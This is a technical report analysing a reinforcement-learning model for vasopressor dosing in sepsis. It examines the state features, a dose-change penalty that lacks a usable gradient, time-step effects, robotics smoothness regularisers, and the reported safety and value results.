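Jia and colleagues had already dropped the time step from the original 48 features, reasoning that doctors would not stop treating a patient just because treatment had lasted a long time. To meet requirement R1, they added the "relative dose change", which brought the total back to 48.

The feature is described as "the relative dose change compared with the previous vasopressor dose", which could be calculated in more than one way. It is more likely a difference in mcg/kg/min than a ratio, because a ratio is undefined when the previous dose was zero, and the most dangerous rises start from zero. If so, it matters which two doses the designers subtracted.

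If both are doses the patient has already received, the feature records the last change. The last change doesn't reveal whether the next action would be a jump, as these cases show:

| Last two levels | Last change | Last dose | Is level 0 next a large change? | Is level 4 next a large change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | No | Yes |
| 2, 2 | 0 | 0.135 | No | No |
| 4, 4 | 0 | 0.786 | Yes | No |
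| 0, 4 | +0.786 | 0.786 | Yes | No |
| 4, 0 | −0.786 | 0 | No | Yes |

The first three patients have the same last change, zero, although they need three different sets of warnings. The last dose separates them.

The original network may already have had the last dose as an input. The 47 features listed in Jia's thesis include the maximum vasopressor dose over four hours. If this means the four hours before the decision, the network could already have identified which actions would be large dose changes. Its policy still made large changes in 35% of patients. In that case, the main fault was that nothing in training discouraged large changes, and the new feature added only the dose before last.

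The four hours might instead be the window in which the doctor gave the dose recorded as the action. The 2020 paper suggests this when it describes the feature as capturing the change between the current dose and the previous one. The network could then recover the previous dose by subtraction. For a patient whose dose rose from 0.04 to 0.27, the inputs would be 0.27 and +0.23, and subtracting the second from the first gives 0.04. On this reading, the feature did supply missing information. But the inputs would also include the doctor's dose for the current window, which the doctor has not yet chosen when the model is supposed to give its advice.

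Developers can avoid the ambiguity by storing the last dose itself and specifying its time. The dose running at the moment of the recommendation is better than a four-hour maximum. If a patient's dose fell from 0.9 to 0.1 during the window, the maximum would still be 0.9, so a recommendation of level 4 would look like a small reduction when it is actually a rise of almost 0.7. The stored dose must also be the one the patient received, not the one the model recommended.

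### Rules that reach further back

Some requirements involve more than two doses, but the same construction works if the designer can find a compact summary of the relevant history. A limit of three large changes per stay needs a counter, and a rule that a vasopressor must run for at least eight hours once started needs a timer. The timer can stop after two windows because longer times don't affect the rule. In both cases, the old value and the latest events determine the new value, so the process remains Markov. Limits on a running total, such as a safety budget, need a feature for the amount that remains.

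Rules about the order of events need a small automaton, which is a finite set of memory states and a table showing how each event moves the system between them. Suppose clinicians require that, after a top dose, the patient spends at least one window at level 1 before the drug stops. Engineers can write this in temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences:

$$\mathbf{G}\left(\text{top} \rightarrow (\neg\text{off}\ \mathbf{W}\ \text{low})\right)$$

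Here "top", "low" and "off" stand for levels 4, 1 and 0. $\mathbf{G}$ means "at every step", and $\neg\text{off}\ \mathbf{W}\ \text{low}$ means that the drug does not stop before level 1 has occurred. An automaton with two memory states can track the rule. A top dose moves it from "Free" to "Weaning", and a dose at level 1 moves it back:

| Memory state | Next dose: level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 or 3 | Level 4 |
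|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free | Free | Free | Free | Weaning |
| Weaning | Free, with a penalty | Free | Weaning | Weaning |

Two patients can both be at level 2, one coming down from level 4 and the other going up from level 0. Stopping the drug breaks the rule only for the patient coming down. The previous-dose feature cannot distinguish them because their last doses are equal, but the memory state $u$ can, because it is "Weaning" for the patient coming down and "Free" for the other. Adding $u$ to the patient's state $s$ makes the penalty a function of $(s, u)$ and $a$.

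A reward machine is an automaton of this kind whose transitions also specify rewards, such as −1 for stopping the drug while in "Weaning". Since the designers know the whole table, they can reuse each recorded step by calculating what the next memory state and reward would have been from every possible memory state. With two memory states, this doubles the training data. The method is valid when the memory state doesn't affect how the environment responds to actions. For example, the order in which a robot has to visit rooms doesn't affect how its wheels turn. The method is doubtful for sepsis, because a patient in "Weaning" has recently had a high dose and may respond differently to the next one.

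Automata can also become large. To enforce a limit on the number of large changes in any 24 hours, an automaton must record which of the last few windows contained one, and six windows have 64 possible patterns. In the worst case, the number of memory states grows doubly exponentially with the length of the temporal-logic formula.

Designers can also let a network learn its own summary of the past. Sun and Tang (2025), in *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, trained a recurrent network to compress all past measurements and doses into 128 numbers, from which it had to reconstruct the current measurements and predict the next ones. Designers don't have to write a rule for such a summary in advance, but it may not preserve the exact last dose unless the network also has to reconstruct doses. Engineers have to test a learned summary to find out what it preserves,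 while they can read a dedicated feature directly.

*Realistic CDSS Drug Dosing* (Zou, Feng and colleagues, 2025) combines recurrent modelling with a different choice of actions. The options include directional dosing, in which the model recommends raising or lowering the current dose. If the largest permitted change is small, the model cannot recommend a sudden jump.

### When different patients share a state

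Adding a feature helps only if the learning method preserves it. The AI Clinician and ICU-Sepsis both use k-means clustering, which groups patients by the overall distance between their features. If 48 features are standardised and roughly independent, two patients chosen at random have an expected squared distance of 96, or 2 per feature. Two patients who differ only in their previous dose, by three standard deviations, have a squared distance of just 9, so they will probably land in the same cluster and receive the same recommendation. To prevent this, a designer can leave the previous dose out of the clustering and define each state as a combination of a cluster and a previous dose level.

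Coarse clusters also distort the choice of treatment. In *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis*, Liu, Greenstein and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on 21,189 intensive-care stays. They point out that healthier patients receive less treatment and survive more often. When a cluster mixes them with sicker patients, low doses appear to work better, and the agent undertreats everyone in the cluster.

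Liu and colleagues compared patients within the same cluster. With ordinary clustering, patients in septic shock had received clearly higher vasopressor doses than other patients in the same state, so doctors were acting on differences that the states did not capture. The researchers then used canonical correlation analysis to find the weighted combinations of features most closely related to treatment, diagnosis and death. When they clustered patients on the top five combinations, the doses within each state became more alike. This weighting would tend to preserve information about previous doses, which predict the next dose well, but it could still discard a feature that matters only for a rare hazard.

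### Treatment features that mislead

Liu and colleagues included the previous 12 hours of vasopressors and fluids in the state. But past treatment also reflects the doctors' judgement of how ill the patient was, which can bias what an agent learns. Among patients on the top dose, for example, doctors tend to keep the sickest on it and reduce the dose for those who are recovering. If the other features don't fully describe the recovery, reducing the dose looks more beneficial than it is, and the agent may recommend a reduction too early.

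Adding detail to the state does not always make a policy more cautious. Lu and colleagues' agents recommended lower doses when the state included past treatment. Separating patients by severity should instead raise doses, because Liu and colleagues found that clusters mixing patients of different severity lead to undertreatment.

Better clustering and treatment history may not have removed the confounding between severity and treatment. Liu and colleagues found no significant difference between the estimated value of the doctors' policy and that of a policy that never gave vasopressors and always gave the lowest fluid level. This could mean that treatment made little difference on average, but uncorrected confounding is at least as plausible an explanation.

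A feature can also mislead because of when it is measured. *Learning to Compress Time-to-Control* (2026), a paper on chronic disease, uses the term "state space contamination" for including features that result from the action being evaluated. Such features bias the evaluation toward the policy that produced the data. The dose from the previous window avoids this problem because it precedes the decision. The maximum dose from the same window as the decision is contaminated. So is blood pressure averaged over that window, because the average includes readings taken after the doctor changed the dose.

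### The length of the time step

The previous-dose feature depends on the length of the time step. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that there is no right length. They chose four hours because it is long enough for doses to change and allows comparison with the earlier model. But a nurse can raise a dose from 0 to 0.8 over four hours in sixteen increments of 0.05. The four-hour data may show this as one large jump, while one-hour data would show four steps of 0.2. A four-hour maximum also does not show a dose that drops to zero for ten minutes and then returns. A threshold of 0.75 per step is therefore a different requirement at each step length, and designers who shorten the step have to set it again.

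Sun and Tang compared time steps of one, two, four and eight hours on the same 18,377 intensive-care stays. Survival earned a reward of 100, and the doctors' policy scored 94.1. When they used one fixed estimate of the doctors' behaviour throughout, policies learned with one-hour and two-hour steps performed best overall. On test data in one-hour steps, these scored 95.8 and 96.3, against 93.3 for the eight-hour policy. On four-hour test data, all four policies scored between 94.4 and 94.9. This is weak evidence that shorter steps improve survival, because the confidence intervals overlap and the ranking changed when a neural network estimated the doctors' behaviour during training.

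Evaluation on recorded data may also miss the harm. In *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026) trained insulin-dosing agents and tested them on 30 virtual patients in a diabetes simulator, where decisions came at irregular times. Every agent trained on four-hour windows did worse than the policy that generated the data, and some did up to 60% worse than agents trained on the original timings. Yet the standard retrospective evaluation, run on the same four-hour data, predicted returns 1.5 to 3 times better than the agents achieved.

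Part of the reason is that fixed windows can reverse cause and effect. Suppose a patient's blood pressure collapses at 13:00 and a nurse raises the vasopressor at 13:10. If the state comes from the window before 12:00, the record shows a dose increase in a stable patient, followed by a collapse. If it comes from the same window as the action, the state contains measurements taken after the increase. Frost and colleagues found that in real intensive-care records, more than 70% of the glucose readings and insulin adjustments that shared a window appeared in the wrong order. They caution that their simulator may exaggerate the damage to performance because its measurements are simple and its decision times are random.

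Semi-Markov methods avoid fixed windows by keeping the actual time between decisions. If $\tau$ is the time until the next decision, the Q-learning target becomes:

$$Q_{\text{target}} = r + \gamma^{\tau} \max_{a'} Q(s', a')$$

Here $r$ is the reward collected in the meantime. *Semi-Markov Offline Reinforcement Learning for Healthcare* (Fatemi, Wu and colleagues, 2022) adapted three offline algorithms in this way. In test environments with variable timing, only the adapted versions learned the best policy. For vasopressors, the state would then hold the current dose and the time since it last changed, and the requirement could limit how much the dose changes per minute.

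### Less data for each state

Every added feature spreads the same records over more situations. Liu and colleagues had 335,703 recorded steps for 200 states and 30 actions, an average of 56 for each state-action combination. Splitting each state into six, one for each previous vasopressor level, would reduce the average to about 9. Many combinations would have no data, because doctors mostly use a few standard treatments.

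ICU-Sepsis shows how sparse data can inflate results. Choudhary and colleagues allow an action in a state only if it occurs there more than 20 times in the records. Under this rule, the best policy in their simulation has a survival rate of 88%, compared with 77% for the real patients. When they lowered the threshold to 5, as in the AI Clinician, the best policy reached an implausible 96%. They suspect this policy relied on rare actions that had turned out well by chance. When they removed allowed actions at random, its results varied more than those of the 88% policy, which supports this explanation.

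Dividing the states by previous dose level helps with safety because a filter on rare actions then also catches rare changes of dose. If doctors stopped the drug directly from the top dose only three times in a given state, the filter removes that option. But it would also remove a sudden increase that was right for a patient in rapid decline, if such emergencies were rare in the records.

A deep Q-network like that of Jia and colleagues generalises between similar patients, so it can easily handle one continuous feature added to 47 others. But it also assigns a value to every jump, including those with no precedent in the data, and it has no table of counts that could be used to filter them out. Liu and colleagues warn that such networks tend to overestimate the value of actions that are rare or absent in the data.

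## Adding a safety penalty to the training loss

Including the previous dose in the state lets the network distinguish a sudden change from a steady dose, but does not discourage sudden changes. Jia and colleagues tried to do that, as required by R3, by adding a penalty for large dose changes to the training loss. The penalty in their published formula is very small and has no gradient that training could use.

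### The modified loss

The loss for the modified policy has three parts:

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(Q_{\text{double-target}} - Q(s,a;\theta)\right)^2\right] + \lambda_1 \max\left(|Q(s,a;\theta)| - 20,\ 0\right) + \lambda_2 \max\left(|V_{\text{change}}| - 0.75,\ 0\right)$$

The squared error is the standard double deep Q-network loss. It compares the target with the network's estimate for the dose the doctor gave, so each training example directly corrects only one of the 25 outputs.

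The $\lambda_1$ term is the existing penalty on Q-values with magnitude above 20. Raghu and colleagues introduced it and also clipped the target network's outputs to ±20. Their printed formula has $|Q - 20|$ in place of $|Q| - 20$. Taken literally, it would penalise a normal Q-value of 8 by $12\lambda_1$ and pull every estimate towards 20. The version above does not penalise that value, which matches the purpose they describe.

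The dose-change penalty is the new part. $V_{\text{change}}$ is the dose the network currently recommends minus the dose in the previous step:

$$V_{\text{change}} = v\left(\arg\max_{a'} Q(s,a';\theta)\right) - v_{\text{prev}}$$

The weight $\lambda_2$ sets the strength of this penalty. Jia and colleagues did not publish its value or that of $\lambda_1$.

### The size of the penalty

The penalty depends on how far a change exceeds the limit, and the largest possible change between median doses is only slightly above the limit of 0.75. The table gives the penalty before it is multiplied by $\lambda_2$, both for this limit and, for comparison, for a limit of 0.5.

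| Move between levels | Change in dose (mcg/kg/min) | Penalty with limit 0.75 | Penalty with limit 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 4 | 0.786 | 0.036 | 0.286 |
| 1 and 4 | 0.746 | 0 | 0.246 |
| 2 and 4 | 0.651 | 0 | 0.151 |
| 3 and 4 | 0.516 | 0 | 0.016 |
| Any move among 0–3 | 0.27 or less | 0 | 0 |

With the 0.75 limit, the penalty is therefore either 0 or 0.036. The Q-learning example earlier in this report had a squared error of about 0.44, so $\lambda_2$ would have to be about 12 for the weighted penalty from one jump to equal that error. If the estimate were wrong by 5 points, the squared error would be 25 and $\lambda_2$ would have to be almost 700.

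A policy can also avoid the penalty without becoming much safer. Going from no drug to level 1 and then to level 4 incurs no penalty, although the second step is still 0.746.

These figures assume that the previous dose is also a level's median. If $v_{\text{prev}}$ is instead the recorded dose, the penalty varies within a level. Stopping the drug from 1.0 gives a penalty of 0.25, while stopping it from 0.5 gives none, even though both are moves from level 4 to level 0.

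Zhang, Qu and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing sepsis treatment strategies via a reinforcement learning model*, reused the dose-change term in a similar network to protect against sudden vasopressor changes. They set the limit to 0.5 and used two-hour steps. At the doses in the table, that limit makes the penalty for the largest jump eight times bigger.

They report smaller dose fluctuations, but their evidence is histograms of how often each policy chose each action. The histograms show less use of vasopressors, but they can't show jumps between consecutive doses because they leave out the order of the doses. The sequences 0, 4, 0, 4 and 0, 0, 4, 4 produce the same histogram, although the first contains three jumps and the second contains one.

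### Why the printed penalty has no gradient

Training adjusts the network's parameters by gradient descent, which calculates how a tiny change in each parameter would change the loss, then moves the parameters in the direction that lowers the loss. A penalty can influence this process only if a tiny change in the parameters changes the penalty.

Suppose a patient received no vasopressor in the previous window, and the network gives these invented Q-values for the five vasopressor levels, with the fluid level held fixed:

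| Vasopressor level | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-value | 8.0 | 7.8 | 7.5 | 7.6 | 8.5 |

The policy recommends level 4, so the penalty is 0.036. If training lowered that level's Q-value to 8.4 or 8.1, the policy would still recommend level 4 and the penalty would still be 0.036. Once the value fell below 8.0, the policy would switch to level 0 and the penalty would drop to zero. The penalty is flat everywhere except at the switch, where it has a step and no gradient exists. In symbols, almost everywhere:

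$$\frac{\partial}{\partial \theta} \max\left(|V_{\text{change}}| - 0.75,\ 0\right) = 0$$

A larger $\lambda_2$ doesn't help, because it multiplies a gradient of zero. Jia and colleagues built their model in TensorFlow, a software library that calculates gradients automatically. Its argmax function returns the index of the chosen action and passes no gradient back to the Q-values.

Jia and colleagues' code may have used a different term from the one in their formula. In the text of both papers, they write that the new term penalises "the output Q-values" when the recommended dose jumps, but the formula penalises the size of the dose change. Adding $\lambda_2 Q(s,a^*;\theta)$ to the loss whenever the recommended action $a^*$ was a jump would fit the text better, and its gradient would lower the Q-value of the jump. They name a public GitHub repository for the code, but it is unclear from their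 published descriptions which version they ran.

If they ran the printed version, the penalty could have affected the policy only outside gradient descent, for example if they used the total validation loss to choose between trained models. Something else, such as the added feature or chance differences between training runs, would then have to explain why the share of patients with large dose changes fell from 35% to 8%.

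### Penalties that training can follow

The usual way to obtain a gradient is to replace the argmax with a softmax, which turns the Q-values into probabilities:

$$p(a) = \frac{e^{Q(s,a;\theta)/\tau}}{\sum_{a'} e^{Q(s,a';\theta)/\tau}}, \qquad \bar{v} = \sum_a p(a)\, v(a)$$

The temperature $\tau$ controls how strongly the probabilities favour the highest Q-value, and $\bar{v}$ is the expected dose. Unlike the recommended dose, the expected dose changes smoothly with every Q-value:

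$$\frac{\partial \bar{v}}{\partial Q(s,a)} = \frac{p(a)\left(v(a) - \bar{v}\right)}{\tau}$$

Designers could then penalise $\max(|\bar{v} - v_{\text{prev}}| - 0.75,\ 0)$. In the example, at a temperature of 1, level 4 has a probability of 0.35 and the policy's expected dose is 0.335. This is far below the limit, so there is no penalty, although the policy recommends a dose of 0.786, which is over the limit. At a temperature of 0.1, level 4 has a probability of 0.99, the expected dose is 0.780 and the penalty is 0.030. The gradient with respect to level 4's Q-value is 0.060, so training now lowers that value.

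But the penalty stops too early. If only level 4's Q-value changes, the expected dose falls to 0.75 and the penalty becomes zero when that Q-value reaches about 8.32. This is still the highest Q-value, so the policy still recommends the jump.

It is better to penalise the probability of a jump, $J$, which is the total probability of all actions that would change the dose by more than 0.75. At a temperature of 1, $J$ is 0.348 in the example, and its gradient with respect to level 4's Q-value is $J(1-J)$, or 0.227. The penalty keeps lowering that Q-value until a jump has almost no probability, although the gradient shrinks as $J$ becomes small.

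A margin penalty compares the best jump directly with the best alternative:

$$\max\left(0,\ \max_{a \in \text{jumps}} Q(s,a;\theta) - \max_{a \notin \text{jumps}} Q(s,a;\theta) + m\right)$$

With a margin $m$ of 0.1, this is 8.5 − 8.0 + 0.1 = 0.6. It lowers level 4's Q-value and raises level 0's until level 0's is higher by 0.1. The table compares the four penalties, assuming that only level 4's Q-value changes.

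| Penalty | Value in the example | Gradient for level 4's Q-value | When it reaches zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printed formula | 0.036 | 0 | Below 8.0 |
| Expected dose, $\tau = 0.1$ | 0.030 | 0.060 | At about 8.32, with the jump still recommended |
| Jump probability, $\tau = 1$ | 0.348 | 0.227 | Never completely |
| Margin, $m = 0.1$ | 0.6 | 1 | At 7.9 |

With the margin penalty, $\lambda_2$ is also the largest predicted benefit that the penalty can override, and clinicians could discuss it in those terms. Suppose the squared error alone would set level 4's Q-value to 8.5 and level 0's to 8.0, with equal weight on each. Minimising the total loss moves each value by $\lambda_2/2$, which changes level 4's lead from 0.5 to $0.5 - \lambda_2$. A weight above 0.5 therefore reverses the recommendation. If the jump had an advantage of 3 points, perhaps because the patient was deteriorating fast,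 the weight would have to exceed 3.

In practice, a smaller weight might be enough. Doctors rarely make large dose changes, so the squared error seldom corrects the Q-values of these jumps directly. All three differentiable penalties can act on those Q-values in any patient's record, even if the doctor made no jump. This makes them useful against overestimated values for actions that are rare in the data. All three still require the previous dose in the state.

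A more general option is to penalise any departure from what doctors usually do. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Management* describes a model with the same 25 actions, trained with a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. If the two distributions are the learned policy and an estimate of the doctors' behaviour, the penalty discourages actions that doctors rarely take. It would specifically discourage jumps in dose only if the estimate accounted for the previous dose.

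### What the penalty does not pass back

A penalty in the training loss applies to the network's output for the current state. Because it is not part of the reward, the Bellman target does not propagate it back to earlier decisions.

Suppose a patient is likely to need the top dose in the next window. Giving level 2 now would keep the later change to 0.651, which is under the limit, while giving no drug now would make the later change exceed it. With a discount factor of 0.99, a 2-point reward penalty for that jump could lower the value of giving no drug now by up to 1.98, so the agent could learn to start the drug earlier. A penalty in the loss discourages the jump only at the step where it would occur, and by then the choice may be between a dangerous increase and too little drug.

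The penalty can still affect earlier states, because lowering a Q-value in the next state may also lower the target for the present state. The size of this effect depends on how training balances the terms of the loss, so nobody sets it deliberately.

When the penalty is kept out of the reward, the reward still describes only the clinical outcome, but the Q-values also include the penalty's effect. If a doctor sees a value of 7.9 for the top dose, it could reflect a poor prognosis or the penalty. Designers can avoid this by using separate networks, an actor that chooses the action and a critic that estimates its value, and applying the penalty only to the actor.

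### Smoothness penalties in robotics

Robotics researchers have used this arrangement for years because learned controllers often switch motors rapidly between high and low power. The actor outputs a continuous quantity, such as motor power, so a penalty on changes in that output has a gradient without a softmax.

Mysore, Mabsout and colleagues (2020), in *Regularizing Action Policies for Smooth Control with Reinforcement Learning*, introduced the best-known version, Conditioning for Action Policy Smoothness (CAPS). It subtracts two penalties from the actor's usual objective $J_\pi$:

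$$J^{\text{CAPS}}_\pi = J_\pi - \lambda_T \left\|\pi(s_t) - \pi(s_{t+1})\right\| - \lambda_S \left\|\pi(s_t) - \pi(\bar{s}_t)\right\|$$

The temporal penalty, weighted by $\lambda_T$, makes actions in consecutive states more similar. The spatial penalty, weighted by $\lambda_S$, compares the action in a state with the action in a slightly altered copy, $\bar{s}_t$, so that measurement noise has less effect. For a sepsis model, the spatial penalty would help with robustness, which R0 does not cover.

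Mysore and colleagues argue that it is better to penalise the actor directly when the desired behaviour depends only on its actions, because a reward affects the actor only through learned value estimates, which may be inaccurate. On a real drone, they compared CAPS with a controller trained with elaborate rewards for smooth flight. The CAPS controller drew less current on average (4.9 amps, compared with 22.9) but followed the pilot's commands less accurately (an error of 9.3 degrees per second, compared with 5.2).

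The temporal penalty would need two changes before it could control drug doses. It compares two of the actor's own outputs, but the hazard depends on the dose the patient actually received. It also uses plain distance, so raising a dose from 0 to 0.786 adds a total penalty of 0.786 whether it happens in one step or ten. Squaring the distance fits the hazard much better, because the penalty becomes 0.618 for a single step and 0.062 in total for ten equal steps.

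Later methods try to smooth actions with less loss of performance:

- *L2C2* (2022) restricts the spatial comparison to states near the path the system actually follows, and it constrains the value function as well. It also contains a warning that too much regularisation can prevent the agent from learning the best policy.
- Grad-CAPS, from *Gradient-based Regularization for Action Smoothness in Robotic Control with Reinforcement Learning* (2024), penalises changes in the size of successive steps. It permits a steady rise, however steep, so a dosing model would still need a limit on each step.
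- ASAP, from *Enhancing Control Policy Smoothness by Aligning Actions with Predictions from Preceding States* (2026), pulls each action towards a prediction made from the previous state.

Ahn, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared these methods with their own, CATS, in *Revisiting Temporal Regularization for Smooth Control in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. CATS uses only a squared temporal penalty, whose weight rises steadily from zero during training. The table shows their results for two simulated robots, the one-legged Hopper (trained with the PPO algorithm) and the four-legged Ant (trained with SAC). The smoothness score measures rapid oscillation in the actions, so lower is better.

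| Method | Hopper: return | Hopper: smoothness score | Ant: return | Ant: smoothness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 2,658 | 1.162 | 3,656 | 2.286 |
| CAPS | 2,440 | 0.471 | 3,482 | 2.264 |
| L2C2 | 2,704 | 1.502 | 2,927 | 2.276 |
| Grad-CAPS | 3,309 | 0.578 | 3,609 | 1.940 |
| ASAP | 2,780 | 0.441 | 3,588 | 1.383 |
| CATS | 3,002 | 0.222 | 4,251 | 0.557 |

Across five tasks and both algorithms, CATS lowered the smoothness score by 63.2% on average. The comparison somewhat favours CATS, because Ahn and colleagues tuned it for these experiments but took the settings for the four other methods from the earlier ASAP work. Results also vary between studies. In the ASAP experiments, CAPS reduced Hopper's score by 83.5% and L2C2 by 21.3%, whereas in the table CAPS reduces it by 59% and L2C2 makes it worse.

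The gradual increase in weight seems to matter. When Ahn and colleagues applied the full weight to Ant from the start, the actions were smoother than with the gradual increase, but the return was 2,572, compared with 3,656 with no penalty. They suggest that the agent needs to explore freely early in training to find good behaviour. An offline sepsis model doesn't explore, so it might benefit less. *DAMPER* (2026) replaces the fixed weight with an adjustment at each update, based on the direction and size of the smoothness gradient relative to the main one. *POISE* (2026) leaves the actor's loss unchanged and smooths the critic's gradients, which would again alter the value estimates.

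None of these scores measures safety directly. A smoothness score averages over a sequence of actions, so a controller can score well and still occasionally make a dangerous jump. In a simulated driving task, *ZAPS-DA* (2026) found that one version of CAPS reduced steering jitter by a factor of 2.7. Another version helped the car reach its destination more often, but its reduction in crashes was not statistically significant.

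## Results of the dose-change experiment

For each test patient, Jia and colleagues found the largest change in vasopressor dose from one four-hour step to the next. This measure reveals a single dangerous jump, which a smoothness score can hide because it averages over many steps. The number of patients with a large change fell from 756 of 2,160 to 170 after the researchers changed the state and the training loss.

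### Design and main result

Jia and colleagues used Sepsis-3 patients from MIMIC-III, excluding those with missing fluid records or erroneous intake or output data, and those from whom doctors might have withdrawn treatment. They describe the split as 80% for training, 10% for validation and 10% for testing, but their counts of 20,938, 2,149 and 2,160 patients are about 83%, 8.5% and 8.5%. The mismatch doesn't favour any policy, because all three were tested on the same patients.

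| Measure | Clinician policy | Original policy | Modified policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with a large dose change | 57 or 60 (3%) | 756 (35%) | 170 (8%) |
| Share of time on a vasopressor | 15% | 38% | 24% |
| Estimated value | 7.16 | 10.9 | 8.07 |

The modified policy made large changes in 77.5% fewer patients than the original policy. For doctors, Jia and colleagues (2020) counted changes of 0.786 mcg/kg/min and found 57 patients, while Jia and colleagues (2021) counted changes above 0.75 and found 60. At the median doses, 0.786 is the only possible change above 0.75, so both counts should include the same patients. Neither paper explains the difference, which is too small to affect the conclusions.

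Some of the improvement may come from using less of the drug, since a patient who never receives a vasopressor can't have a jump. Vasopressor use fell by 37%, but the number of patients with jumps fell by much more, so lower overall use probably doesn't explain all of the improvement. However, every large change involves the top dose, level 4. If the modified policy mainly avoided that dose, it would make fewer jumps without having learned to change doses gradually. Data on how often each policy recommended level 4 would help to settle this.

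For the safety case, Jia and colleagues ranked the features by their importance to each policy. The SOFA score ranked first for both the clinician policy and the modified policy, but the modified policy relied on it less and gave more weight to other signs of shock. The researchers caution that the clinician policy reflects only what the database recorded, which may differ from what the doctors had in mind.

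### Does the modified policy meet R0?

In 2021 Jia and colleagues concluded that the modified policy met R0, the requirement to stay close to clinician practice. Their results support the weaker claim that it was much closer to that practice than the original policy. The modified policy still made large dose changes in nearly three times as many patients as the doctors did. The difference was 5.1 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 3.8 to 6.4 if the two groups are treated as independent, so chance does not plausibly explain it. In 2020 they had claimed only that the modified policy was safer and closer to the doctors' behaviour.

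The 0.75 threshold makes the result harder to interpret. The 2021 results table has two categories, "small-medium" for changes up to 0.75 and "large" for anything above. The first category therefore combines patients whose dose never changes with patients who go straight from level 1, 2 or 3 to the top dose.

The "large" category shrank by 586 patients, but the table doesn't show how much smaller their largest changes became. A policy could empty this category by recommending level 1 instead of level 0 before and after every top dose, and patients would be in almost as much danger. This extreme case is unlikely, because Jia and colleagues report that their plot of each patient's largest change shows much smoother recommendations overall. A count of patients at each size of change would show how large the improvement was.

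The threshold also has little clinical basis, because the evidence Jia and colleagues cite for it concerns the size of a dose, not the size of a change in dose.

Counting patients doesn't show how often jumps occur, because a patient with one large change counts the same as a patient with ten. It also ignores the length of each patient's record, and a shorter record has fewer chances for a jump. *Off-Policy Evaluation Under Nonignorable Missing Data* (2025) found that around 72% of patients in a sepsis dataset had incomplete treatment records for the study period, because they had left intensive care early or died. Short records affect all three policies, but the 8% figure may be too low for patients who need the full period of treatment. A rate per 100 dosing decisions would avoid both problems.

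### The missing ablation

An ablation study removes one component of a method at a time to find out what each contributes. Jia and colleagues added the dose-change feature and the penalty together, so they tested only two of the four possible versions:

| Dose-change feature | Penalty in the training loss | Patients with a large change |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 756 |
| Yes | No | Not reported |
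| No | Yes | Not reported |
| Yes | Yes | 170 |

If the feature alone reduced the count to about 170, the penalty would have contributed nothing, as expected from its printed formula, which has no gradient. If the penalty alone had the same effect, the network either already had enough information about the previous dose or had learned to avoid the top dose for everyone. The penalty-only version can be trained because the training program can look up the previous dose in the record even if the network does not receive it as input.

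Chance is a third possible explanation. Lu and colleagues found that their sepsis agents' recommendations changed with the random seed, so researchers would need to train each version several times. Removing the time step from the features can't explain the fall, because the original policy didn't have that feature either.

The gap matters because the new feature and the penalty are separate controls in the safety case, each against a different cause of the hazard. If either has no effect, the safety case overstates the model's protection. Other researchers could use the public code as a starting point for training the two missing versions.

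### Recommendations for patients whom doctors treated

Nobody followed either learned policy, so each patient's next recorded condition depended on what the doctor had given. Suppose a doctor gives a patient no vasopressor and the policy disagrees throughout:

| Four-hour window | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level the doctor gave | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Level the policy recommended | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

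The recommendation never changes from one window to the next, but in every window after the first it differs by 0.786 from the dose the patient was actually receiving. A doctor who accepted the advice in window 3 would change the dose by that amount. Jia and colleagues describe the hazard as a recommendation that moves between level 0 and level 4 in consecutive steps, which suggests that they compared recommendations with each other. However, their penalty uses the previous dose in the record.

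Both comparisons are also limited because the patient never received the drug, so the record can't show how the drug would have changed the policy's next recommendation. If the patient had received the top dose in window 1, their blood pressure would probably have risen, and the policy might then have recommended stopping the drug in window 2.

The modified policy's extra feature also came from the doctors' doses, which rarely changed abruptly. In real use, the feature would depend partly on the policy's own advice and might take values that were rare in the training data. The 8% rate was therefore measured on patients whose doses were chosen by doctors, and it could be higher or lower if doctors followed the policy. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that ethical and legal constraints prevented them from testing the policy on patients, and they present these results as an assessment to do before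 any trial.

### The estimated value of the three policies

To estimate how patients would do under each learned policy, Jia and colleagues used model-based off-policy evaluation. They fitted a model of the patients to the data, consisting of estimated transition probabilities $\hat P$ and estimated rewards $\hat R$. From these they calculated the value of following a policy $\pi$ from any state:

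$$\hat V^{\pi}(s) = \hat R(s,\pi(s)) + \gamma \sum_{s'} \hat P(s' \mid s,\pi(s))\, \hat V^{\pi}(s')$$

The original policy scored an average of 10.9 over the test patients' records, the modified policy 8.07 and the doctors 7.16. The estimated gain over the doctors is therefore 3.74 for the original policy and 0.91 for the modified policy, which is 24% of the original gain.

The reward is +15 for survival and −15 for death, so a value $V$ corresponds to a survival rate of roughly $(V+15)/30$, ignoring discounting and the smaller intermediate rewards. By this estimate, survival would be about 74% under the doctors, 86% under the original policy and 77% under the modified policy. The safety changes would have reduced the gain over the doctors from 12 percentage points to 3.

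Jia and colleagues accept this loss, writing that the original policy seems to have a higher value but the modified policy is safer because it avoids sudden changes. They also note that the modified policy still gives more vasopressor than doctors do, which they consider consistent with earlier findings that sepsis patients might benefit from more. However, the only evaluation evidence in their safety case is the count of dose changes, so a regulator reading it would not learn how much the modifications reduced the estimated benefit.

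The modified policy may have lost less performance than estimated, because neither the reward nor the patient model directly includes the harm from a sudden dose change. If sudden changes kill some patients in ways the model doesn't include, 10.9 is too high.

The comparison with doctors is also uneven. The doctors' 7.16 is an average of rewards from real records, while the other two values come from the fitted model. If the model overestimates rewards, it inflates only the learned policies' values. Jia and colleagues could have checked this by running the doctors' policy through the same model and seeing whether it scored about 7.16. They also give no confidence intervals, though small errors matter here. The modified policy keeps 24% of the gain, but it would keep only 11% if its true value were 0.5 lower, or 38% if it were 0.5 higher.

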